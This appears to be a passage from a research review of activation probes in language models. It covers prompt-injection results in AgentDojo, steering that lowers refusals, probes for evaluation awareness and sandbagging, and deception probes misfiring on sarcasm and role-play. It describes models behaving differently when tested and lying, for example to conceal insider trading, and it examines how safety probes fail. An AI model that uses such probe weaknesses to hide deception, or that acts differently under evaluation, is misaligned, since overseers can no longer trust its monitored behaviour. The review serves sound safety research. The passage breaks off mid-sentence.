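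Better evidence comes from changing which text the vectors are added to. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use software tools, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output, such as a list of bank transactions. Lowering trust in both the user's messages and the tool outputs reduced successful attacks in all six models, and in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model the rate fell from 14.3% to 1.1%. Lowering trust in the user's messages alone didn't reduce successful attacks, and in the same Qwen model the rate rose to 21.2%. If the vectors simply made a model more cautious or more inclined to refuse, we would expect some protection in both cases. Instead, they seem to affect how much the model relies on the text they are added to.

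Reliance and compliance remain connected. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, lowering trust raised refusals of harmful tasks from 45% to 70%, and raising trust reduced them to 6%. A model that trusts its user less should refuse more often, so this doesn't show that the vectors represent refusal, though they may partly do so. A more specific worry is that the vectors represent hedging. In the printed examples, distrustful replies often add a condition or ask the user to double-check, and Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may capture doubt. Researchers could separate doubt about the user from a hesitant style by using pairs in which the trusting reply also contains a caveat, but about something other than the user's claim.

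### Good intentions or good manners?

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used models' own judgements of users instead of assigning personas to the users. They gave three models multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 58,000 texts, such as whether the user's intent was good-faith or abusive. They then trained a representation of 128 numbers, computed from the model's activations, to reproduce the answers.

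Written personas may be a poor substitute for real users. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts in which users stated their attributes. These probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural text, where probes trained on the models' judgements of natural text scored 0.70 to 0.72. The two sets of probes differed in their labels as well as their prompts, since the first used what the user stated and the second used what the model inferred. Still, a trust probe trained on obviously responsible and manipulative characters could easily miss subtler signs in a real conversation.

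The models' representations of a user's intent and manner were closely related. Holmov and colleagues computed directions for four changes in the user: from adversarial to benign, from hostile to conversational, from sceptical of AI to trusting it, and from intolerant of its errors to tolerant. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.91. The researchers suggest that the models use a single axis to classify users. If so, the models may represent a rude person with good intentions in much the same way as an attacker.

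The choice of texts could also produce this result. About 27,000 were ordinary conversations from the WildChat collection, and about 31,000 were adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. If the models judged most WildJailbreak users to be adversarial, hostile, sceptical and intolerant, all four directions would contain the same general difference between the two sources. Recomputing the directions from WildChat alone would show how much of the 0.91 remains.

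Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards benign intent reduced its refusals of a fixed set of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Steering with a direction for the user's gender had about the same effect as random steering, so the drop isn't just a result of disturbing the model. But users with bad intentions tend to make harmful requests, so the direction could have made the request seem less harmful rather than making the user seem better-intentioned.

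Matched sets like those of Uppaal and colleagues, which vary the intent while keeping the task and its complexity constant, would remove much of the topic difference. They would not separate trust in the user from the harmfulness of the request, because a request becomes more harmful as its purpose does. Separating the two requires varying the user's character independently of the request. For example, a user who has just described planning a burglary might ask for a bread recipe, and a well-meaning user might ask for something dangerous without realising it. The would-be burglar should score low on a direction for trust in the user even when asking about bread, but the bread request should not register as harmful on a direction for harmfulness.

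## Does the probe detect a test or the layout of a test?

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than it does with real users. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that it might also do badly on purpose, to hide dangerous abilities. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

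Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested doesn't work well, because the question hints that it is. With a probe, there is no need to ask, but training one requires examples of tests and of ordinary use. Researchers usually take the tests from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that a computer can mark, and the ordinary prompts from people's conversations with chatbots. Questions that can be marked automatically tend to have fixed layouts, such as four lettered options or a maths problem with a single number as its answer. People who want help rarely write that way, so the two sets differ in layout almost as consistently as in purpose.

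Nguyen and colleagues checked for some simple cues of this kind. Their best-generalising probe, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. But neither baseline can detect a list of answer options. The researchers also read the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts. Those that the probe classified as tests often had more structure, and they included some maths questions from ordinary use.

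### Crossing purpose with layout

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied purpose and layout separately, which gives four kinds of prompt:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Benchmark questions, from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Reformatted requests, from ShareGPT |
| Free-form text | Dialogue openings, from MuTual | Ordinary requests, from ShareGPT |

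MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark on academic subjects, ARC is a multiple-choice benchmark on school science, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. To make the reformatted requests, the language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted users' requests by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewrote the suitable ones in the style of one of these benchmarks. Its instructions were to preserve the task, avoid mentioning evaluation and leave out the answer.

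Length was a confound, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ordinary request had 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ordinary requests from each band, for a total of 1,076 prompts of each kind. This matched only those two groups; the reformatted requests were slightly longer, and the dialogue openings were shorter.

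DeepSeek sometimes filled in an answer despite its instructions. A probe trained in the usual way classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these leaked answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the leaked answers had reduced the measured effect of layout.

The probes used logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, as earlier studies had done. The paired probe used 80% of the prompts from all four groups for training and the rest for testing. At layer 24, they classified these shares of each group as tests:

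| | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | Ordinary requests | Reformatted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended label | test | test | not a test | not a test |
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired probe | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The results at other layers were similar. The standard probe made its errors because it was responding to layout, not formal language. When DeepSeek made the requests sound academic but left them as free-form text, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

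The standard training data couldn't have prevented these errors. Every test in it has a benchmark layout and every ordinary request lacks one, so a classifier that uses only layout is right as often as one that uses only purpose, however many examples the data contains. Suppose activations had a purpose coordinate, 1 for tests and 0 otherwise, and a layout coordinate, 3 for benchmark layouts and 0 otherwise. The difference in means between benchmark questions and ordinary requests is then (1, 3). Taking the dot product of each prompt's coordinates with this difference gives benchmark questions a score of 10, reformatted requests 9, dialogue openings 1 and ordinary requests 0. A threshold of 5, halfway between the two training groups, classifies reformatted requests as tests and dialogue openings as non-tests, which is the standard probe's pattern of errors.

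With equal numbers of all four kinds, the average test is at (1, 1.5) and the average non-test is at (0, 1.5). The difference is (1, 0), so the effect of layout cancels out. A classifier that used only layout would be right half the time. Zhao and colleagues used the same principle when they crossed harmfulness with refusal, but they had to search for their exceptional prompts, while Devbunova could have a model write some of hers.

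### What the paired probe may have learned

The paired probe's success is harder to interpret than the standard probe's failure, mainly because of the dialogue openings from *MuTual*. *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned English listening exams for Chinese students into 8,860 problems in which a model reads a conversation and picks the most logical of four replies. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each conversation, which removes the replies and nearly everything else that makes the problem a test. One conversation begins with a man telling a woman that she forgot her phone. Nothing in that remark suggests a test, so the standard probe was arguably right to classify such openings as ordinary use.

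The paired probe may have identified all of them by learning to recognise MuTual. The openings are short remarks between two people, and few users would address a chatbot that way. A random split puts prompts from every source in both the training and the test data, so a probe that recognises the sources can classify nearly every prompt correctly without detecting whether it is a test. Fomin found with malicious prompts that a probe that does almost perfectly on familiar sources can do considerably worse on new ones.

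The benchmark questions also seem to have a recognisable signature. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts and examined individual features in a small Gemma model. One feature's activation averaged 12.3 on the benchmark questions, but at most 1.7 on any version of the users' requests and 0.04 on the dialogue openings. This feature distinguishes real benchmark questions from imitations, but it can't represent tests in general if the dialogue openings count as tests. A probe on Llama could combine a cue like this with another for MuTual.

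To estimate how much source recognition contributes, researchers could train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and ordinary requests in one class and reformatted requests and dialogue openings in the other. If activations contained only purpose and layout, as in the example above, no linear probe could get more than three of the four groups right. A probe that learned this grouping as well as it learned purpose would have to be using something specific to the sources.

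Devbunova did test both probes on 920 prompts from two unfamiliar sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, and both probes classified every prompt as ordinary use. Devbunova concludes that probes for evaluation awareness shouldn't serve as general safety monitors, but the result is also evidence about what the paired probe learned. If the first line of an exam dialogue counts as a test because of its source, then a prompt from a safety benchmark should too, and the paired probe missed all of them. However, a real user could easily send a blunt request for bomb instructions, so the model may not have taken these prompts for tests.

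The same difficulty affects the reformatted requests. Evaluation awareness concerns whether the model represents a prompt as a test, and a question with four lettered options looks like a test even if it began as a user's request. If Llama represented the reformatted requests as tests, the standard probe's 94.5% could accurately reflect that error. Layout would then be both a confound and part of the evidence Llama uses to identify tests.

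Asking models directly doesn't settle this. When Nayan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to identify tests, its AUROC was 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts, and the best of 32 model runs reached only 0.622. They infer that the models had relied on format. But we'd also expect near-chance performance if the text of many prompts gives no clue to their intended label. Nayan and colleagues also built probes from separate contrastive prompts, so these probes couldn't have learned the four sources. On ten Gemma models, their AUROCs were 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer, but 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over all layers. Some information about purpose may carry over, but much less than the paired probe's results suggest.

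Devbunova tested only one model, and larger ones may rely less on layout. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but roughly 60% for models with about 12 billion. The larger models more often recognised a benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so repeating the four-way experiment on larger models would be more informative than asking them for reasons.

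### Sixteen matched pairs

Heidari and colleagues avoided benchmark layouts by building their direction from 16 pairs of short statements used in earlier work, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer, they subtracted the mean activation at the final token of the test statements from the mean for the real-use statements, then scaled the result to length 1. A higher score therefore means a prompt looks more like real use.

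The statements in each pair are similar in style, length and topic, and none has answer options, so the direction can't reflect a difference in benchmark layout between the two sets. But words like "evaluator" and "benchmark" appear only in the test statements, so the direction may respond to any mention of testing, including a teacher's request for help marking an exam. With so few pairs, it may also depend on their exact wording, a problem Noël examines.

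Heidari and colleagues tested the direction on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The test set contained 100 prompts from WildChat and 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe. In every model, the direction's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The direction's AUROC fell below 0.5 at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models.

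Matching the training pairs didn't remove the confounds from this test set. Many MASK prompts give the model a role, such as a shop manager whose boss wants the real reason for a closure kept quiet, and few WildChat prompts resemble that. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets differ in topic, style and length, but consider surface features unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. Even if they are right, a prompt's score depends on everything in the prompt that overlaps with the direction. Suppose recognising a test changes the score by 1. If role-play has a vector of length 5 and a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to the direction, it also changes the score by 5 × 0.2 = 1.

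One model's results suggest that something like this happens. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron, the last-token score separated the two sets only in the earliest layers, where activations still mostly reflect the tokens themselves. Averaging over all tokens separated the sets in the middle layers, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. With the threshold and orientation that worked for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, another benchmark, the scores for MASK were reversed, which shouldn't happen if the direction represents tests in general.

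The direction's scores also correlated only weakly with signs of evaluation awareness in the models' responses. GPT-5.4 rated responses to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0, for no sign of evaluation awareness, to 3, for changing the answer because of it. At least 93.9% of each model's responses got 0. The rank correlation between these ratings and the direction's scores was below 0.19 in every model, and random directions did better in four of the six. The direction could still be detecting evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and ratings this uniform leave little variation to predict.

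Steering had a clearer effect. Pushing activations towards the test side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo and 0.2 in the larger one. Steering may have made the models represent their situation as a test, or it may have made them more likely to write about evaluation because the direction was built from sentences about evaluators.

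Heidari and colleagues also tracked the direction through Olmo's training. It already separated the sets to some extent in the base models, and separated them better after the first stage of training on example responses. The directions from that stage onward were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, while the base models' directions had similarities of 0.72 and 0.83 with the later ones. Training on example responses therefore changes how a model represents these statements, but the same stage also teaches it the chat format.

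In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested a direction from the same 16 pairs against a label that came from the model instead of the dataset. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation. They computed the direction on the original model and used it to predict, before the trained model began to reason, whether it would add the symbol. The AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.50 on three of four datasets. On the fourth, the BBH reasoning tasks, it was 0.931, but the prompt's opening word, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol even better, at 0.973. A direction computed from the original model's own remarks about being tested had a higher median AUROC overall, 0.661 against 0.485.

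Training could have moved the relevant information to a different direction, so the poor results don't prove that the 16 pairs fail on ordinary models. The symbol also isn't independent of layout, since it appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU but only 5% of answers to HarmBench. But layout alone didn't determine it, because the MMLU figure fell to 0.1% on the same questions when the instructions said that the model wasn't being evaluated. Running the probe on those questions under both instructions would help separate the two explanations, since its scores should be similar if it detects layout and different if it detects the model's belief. The control instruction would also need to mention evaluation, so that the word itself couldn't account for any difference in scores.

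## How much does the result depend on the chosen wording?

Heidari and colleagues built their direction from 16 pairs of statements, but they could have chosen many other pairs. They kept the pairs separate from their test prompts, so overlap between the two can't explain the direction's score. Testing on more prompts would measure that score more precisely, but it wouldn't show how a direction built from 16 other pairs would score.

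The problem is worse in a study that uses only one wording to tell the model it is being tested. Even if the researchers put that wording in front of a thousand questions, they have sampled only one of the many that could express the same idea.

### Words and faces as samples

Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine a brain region that responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Most researchers would report that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs. To support that conclusion, they would need to account for how much the response varies from one noun to another, as well as from one volunteer to another. Testing more volunteers on the same six words only makes the estimate for those words more precise.

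Clark (1973) called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Statisticians treat a factor as fixed if an experiment includes every value of interest, and as random if the values are a sample from a larger population. The words in an experiment are usually a sample, but researchers often analysed them as if they were the only words of interest. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that tests allowing for variation among participants or among words, but not both, can produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that similar biases affect social psychology, and proposed a statistical model that treats both participants and stimuli as samples.

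The correction can overturn a finding. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and 3 geometric shapes. In the usual analysis, the amygdala responded more to angry faces than to fearful ones, and the difference was 3.3 times its standard error. When the analysis allowed for variation among individual faces, the ratio fell to 0.7, which is no evidence of a difference. In a task that drew on more than 7,000 arithmetic problems, the same correction reduced the average ratio by only 4%.

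### Thirty-six ways to contrast a test with ordinary use

Noël applied this reasoning to probes for evaluation awareness. He wrote six introductions that tell a model it is being tested and six that describe ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second, giving 36 pairs. For each pair, he put both introductions in front of the same tasks and computed a direction as the difference in means, so the task text couldn't account for any difference between the 36 directions.

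He then tested each direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. Each direction's score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The three pairs below share one test framing, in which human supervisors monitor the session for bad behaviour:

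| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that larger models recognise tests better if they used only the first pair, and worse if they used only the third, although nearly all of the decline with the third pair is between the two smallest models.

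Correlations across only four models could be noise, so Noël split the test prompts into random halves 20 times and measured how the score changed with model size on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. The choice of test prompts therefore explains little of the difference between pairs. But both halves used the same four models. Four other models of the same sizes might give a pair a different slope, and then neither slope would be good evidence of the effect of size.

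Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families:

| Family | Number of models | Range of correlations with size | Share of pairs with a positive correlation | Share of score variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

In every family, most pairs gave a positive correlation between model size and score, so larger models may have a slight tendency to score higher. But a test using only one pair would have found the opposite between a sixth and two fifths of the time.

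### Two studies that disagree

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores rise with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports no such pattern in 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion, while in Qwen2.5 it went up and down.

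Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, because both studies' correlations fall within the range from his single experiment. But nearly any correlation would fall within that range. The two studies also seem to have built their directions from the same 203 questions. They tested different models and may have processed the prompts differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Noël's experiment shows that wording can produce opposite conclusions, but it doesn't show that wording caused this disagreement.

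Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its scores didn't follow the expected pattern, and they cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. If this exposure made the small models score unusually high, it should do so whatever the framing. In Noël's experiment, however, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones under only 18 of the 36 pairs. High scores for small models therefore don't establish that they had seen the questions.

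### How similar are the directions?

Noël also compared the directions themselves, in ten models from four families. When he split the tasks in half and used the same pair of framings to build a direction from each half, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had an average similarity of only 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The near-perfect agreement within a pair follows partly from the design. Both sides of each subtraction contain the same task, so the task mostly cancels and leaves the difference between the framings. A direction computed from a single task had a similarity of 0.9925 to the full direction. The number of items matters more when the wording also varies between items. In Manek's released question set, where the questions differ in wording, a direction from one question had a similarity of only 0.138 to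 the full direction.

The average similarity of 0.375 includes pairs of directions that share a test or deployment framing. Noël found that 27.3% of the directions' variance was common to all the framing pairs, 39.9% was specific to the test framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. These shares imply a similarity of only about 0.27 between directions with no framing in common. The common part is the best candidate for a representation of being tested, although it could also reflect vocabulary that the test framings share. Averaging all 36 directions would partly cancel the specific parts, so the common part would account for about 70% of the average's squared length.

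Wording also affects directions for truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares directions computed with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct. It finds that even unrelated text of the same length changes the direction considerably in most layers, though less than the instruction does. Probes trained with the unrelated text still transferred to other tasks about as well as those trained without it. Two directions can therefore differ considerably and work about equally well, as Llorente-Saguer found for harm.

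### More items or more wordings?

Noël used generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, to divide the variation in scores among models, framings and items. A framing pair affects a comparison between models if it raises some models' scores more than others and so changes their order, which is called an interaction. Raising every model's score equally wouldn't affect the comparison. Across the 36 pairs, agreement between the rankings of the four Qwen2.5 models was 0.066, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

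Reliability measures how well average scores reflect lasting differences between models. It ranges from 0 to 1:

reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × framing) ÷ k + V(model × item) ÷ n + V(residual) ÷ (k × n)]

- V(model) is the variance between models that would remain after averaging over all possible framings and items.
- V(model × framing) is the variance that arises because different framing pairs favour different models.
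- V(model × item) is the corresponding variance for items.
- V(residual) is the variance that none of these terms explains.
- k is the number of framing pairs, and n is the number of blocks of items. Noël divided his items into four blocks.

Using more framing pairs reduces the second and fourth terms in the denominator, and using more items reduces the third and fourth. Noël's results imply that if V(model) is 1, V(model × framing) is about 46 and V(model × item) is about 3.4. With one framing pair and unlimited items, only the first two terms remain, so reliability can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 46) = 0.021. With unlimited framing pairs and four blocks of items, it can reach 1 ÷ (1 + 3.4 ÷ 4) = 0.541. Increasing both enough would bring reliability close to 1.

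The conventional target is 0.80. If models differ as little as these four seem to, reaching it would take at least 184 framing pairs, even with unlimited items, because 46 ÷ k must be at most 0.25. Noël's estimate of about 9 pairs assumes that models differ as much as published scores suggest. For OLMo-2, where he measured larger differences between models, he calculated that 10 pairs would be enough.

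Recombining existing framings is a poor substitute for writing new ones. Noël's 36 pairs are built from only 12 texts, so one unusual test framing affects six pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gives a reliability of 0.629 for the full experiment, but accounting for the reuse gives 0.257.

The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in Qwen2.5, but this may be because the four models hardly differ in evaluation awareness, not because the method is insensitive. No instrument can reliably rank models that are nearly the same, and the four models' scores, averaged over all framing pairs, spanned only 0.023. The larger share in OLMo-2 suggests that 0.8% isn't typical of every family.

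### Scrambled labels as a baseline

A high score can also come from the measuring procedure. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this with probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

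Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could memorise almost any labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

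*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe. Activations encode which word the model is processing, and this helps a probe learn the random labels. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5% on a control task, which made the method look unselective even though other tests suggested it was selective.

Researchers can also design a control for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROCs were higher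 than those of the control probes by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen, so the real probes detected more than position. Studies of harm could use the same design by shuffling the harmful and harmless labels within each topic. A probe that relied only on topic would then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Noël needed a different control because a difference in means isn't fitted to the prompts used for scoring and can't memorise their labels. He instead asked how well a direction would score if its construction contained no information about testing. In the set that Manek released, each question appears with two answers, one labelled as evaluation and the other as deployment. The real direction is the average difference between their activations. Noël reversed the subtraction for a random selection of questions:

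scrambled direction = average of s × (a − b)

Here a and b are the activations for the two answers to a question, and s is randomly 1 or −1. The scrambled direction uses the same text, model and procedure as the real one, but the labels no longer have any consistent meaning.

Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, scrambled directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while scrambled directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

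Scrambled directions score so well partly because the score is the best result from any layer and treats results below 0.5 the same as results equally far above it, so chance can only raise it. The prompts are also easy to tell apart because those labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, a layout difference like the one Devbunova studied. A word-count classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, and almost any direction captures some of the difference.

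The relevant comparison is whether the real direction scores higher than scrambled ones usually do, so a baseline of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of a published score is spurious. Noël therefore required a published score to exceed the scrambled average by at least two standard deviations. One of the four models met this threshold with one prompt format and two others met it with the other format, but none met it with both. These probes may detect something about testing, but the evidence for any given model depends on the prompt format.

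Probing doesn't always have this problem. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes that tracked whether a count was odd or even were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%.

Noël extended the comparison to the harmful and harmless instructions from Arditi and colleagues' study of refusal. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept passed the two-standard-deviation test. This is weak evidence against refusal directions, because their AUROCs were close to 1 and the baseline was also high, which left little room for a difference. It also doesn't undermine Arditi and colleagues' main finding, which came from removing and adding the direction, not from classifying prompts.

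### Choices that papers leave out

Two research groups can use the same wording and models and still get different scores, because they may search different layers for the best one, shorten long prompts or leave them whole, and keep or drop blank tokens before averaging. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published description. In one analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source. At one point, a change in the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of one of his main results.

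The prompt format can matter as much as the wording. Manek's published score for the smallest Qwen2.5 model was 0.211. Scrambled directions averaged 0.148 with one of the two formats in the released code and 0.206 with the other. The code doesn't record which format produced the published score. Chaudhary and colleagues found that a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model scored substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

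Choosing the best layer inflates every score, and models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. When Noël subtracted an estimate of this inflation from the scores of Chaudhary and colleagues, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël didn't apply the scrambled-label test, which would have required running all 15 models again.

Manek's main finding is less secure. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was near the end of the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but near the start of those with 14 and 32 billion. Noël found that many layers scored almost equally well, so small changes in the test prompts could change which layer scored best. When he resampled the prompts, the best layer typically varied over 26% of a model's depth, and in one model over 83%. Manek's reported shift is larger than the typical variation and may be real, but the best layer's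 position is too unstable to establish it.

Noël's conclusions are limited because his main estimates come from four models in one family and he wrote all 12 framings himself. The framings are long and elaborate, unlike Heidari and colleagues' one-line statements, so they may vary more than the wordings researchers would normally choose. He also tested all the directions on one set of prompts with an obvious difference in layout. Some of the apparent effect of wording may come from how strongly each framing pair happens to align with that difference. Repeating the experiment on prompts with matched layouts would show how much of the instability remains.

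### What to report

Noël recommends reporting the score for every framing pair, because a single average would hide the variation that matters most. Researchers comparing models should also vary both sides of the contrast, because changing only the description of ordinary use reversed the trend with model size (see the table above).

Studies should also report the scores of scrambled directions under the same procedure, and how much those scores vary. Without knowing the variation, readers can't tell whether a published score of 0.21 is clearly better than a baseline of 0.15.

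Researchers should report the exact prompt format, the layers they searched, the tokens they averaged and how they shortened any prompts. Releasing the code and activations also helps, though Noël found two released score files in which the layers and prompts seem to have been swapped. Correcting the apparent swap would change the sign of a published correlation with size.

The same advice applies to directions for harm, refusal and trust, which researchers also tend to build from a single prompt set. Following it doesn't have to take much computing time. Noël's main experiments on ten models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

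## Do deception probes respond to lying or to its setting?

Noël's advice to vary the wording matters especially for deception probes, because researchers often build them from a single pair of instructions. The reference design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). The researchers used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They then inserted the same simple fact as the model's reply after both instructions, and trained a logistic regression to predict from the reply's activations which instruction had come before.

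They left out the last five tokens of every reply. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the activations then stop at a point like "The blue whale is the", before the words that make the sentence true or false. The probe therefore has to rely on the instruction's effect on the model. It worked surprisingly well on lies the model chose to tell in other scenarios, such as concealing insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

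Using the same reply on both sides removes differences in topic and wording from the reply, but not from the instruction. At least five other properties tend to accompany deception in training or test data:

- **False statements.** Most lies are false, but so are jokes, fiction and honest mistakes.
- **Role-play.** Researchers often elicit lies by giving the model a character to play.
- **Disobedience.** A model told to be dishonest disobeys if it states a true fact.
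- **Unlikely text.** Models usually give false statements a lower probability than true ones.
- **Talk about lying.** Prompts that produce lies often mention dishonesty, secrets or a reason to hide something.

### Sarcasm, recitation and role-play

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using replies that were not meant to deceive anyone. One probe was trained on the instruction pairs and the other on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. In the sarcasm test, for example, the model called the Mona Lisa "completely-underappreciated". In the recital test, it played an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

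| Harmless task | Share of replies flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, recital | 87% to 100% with both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% with the instruction probe, 96% with the role-play probe |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | under 36% with both probes |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, falsehood or the subject of deception, and not to an intent to deceive. Their results also suggest that a deceptive sentence alone isn't enough to trigger the probes. The recital and translation tests both reuse deceptive replies from the role-play data, but the probes flagged far fewer translations than recitals. Part of the reason may be that the printed translation ends with the model's own comment on how well it preserved the tone, and honest commentary like this would lower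 the average score. The alien test may contain few falsehoods, since the alien in the printed example correctly names Russia as the largest country.

Whether the peasant results count as errors depends on the definition of lying. Gupta and colleagues label the peasant's false beliefs honest because the character is sincere. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count as a lie any statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant, even if the statement suits the role. They argue that users see the same false content either way. By their definition, a probe that flags a medieval physician's claims about bloodletting is correct. A developer has to choose one of these definitions before interpreting a probe's false-positive rate on role-play.

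### Setting truth against obedience

von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models to questions such as whether the Moon landing was staged. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. Most older probes separated the true answers from the false ones, but so would any probe that recognised the system prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character's prompt. A true answer now breaks character and is a less likely continuation.

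They also built three smaller tests that each set truth against one possible confound:

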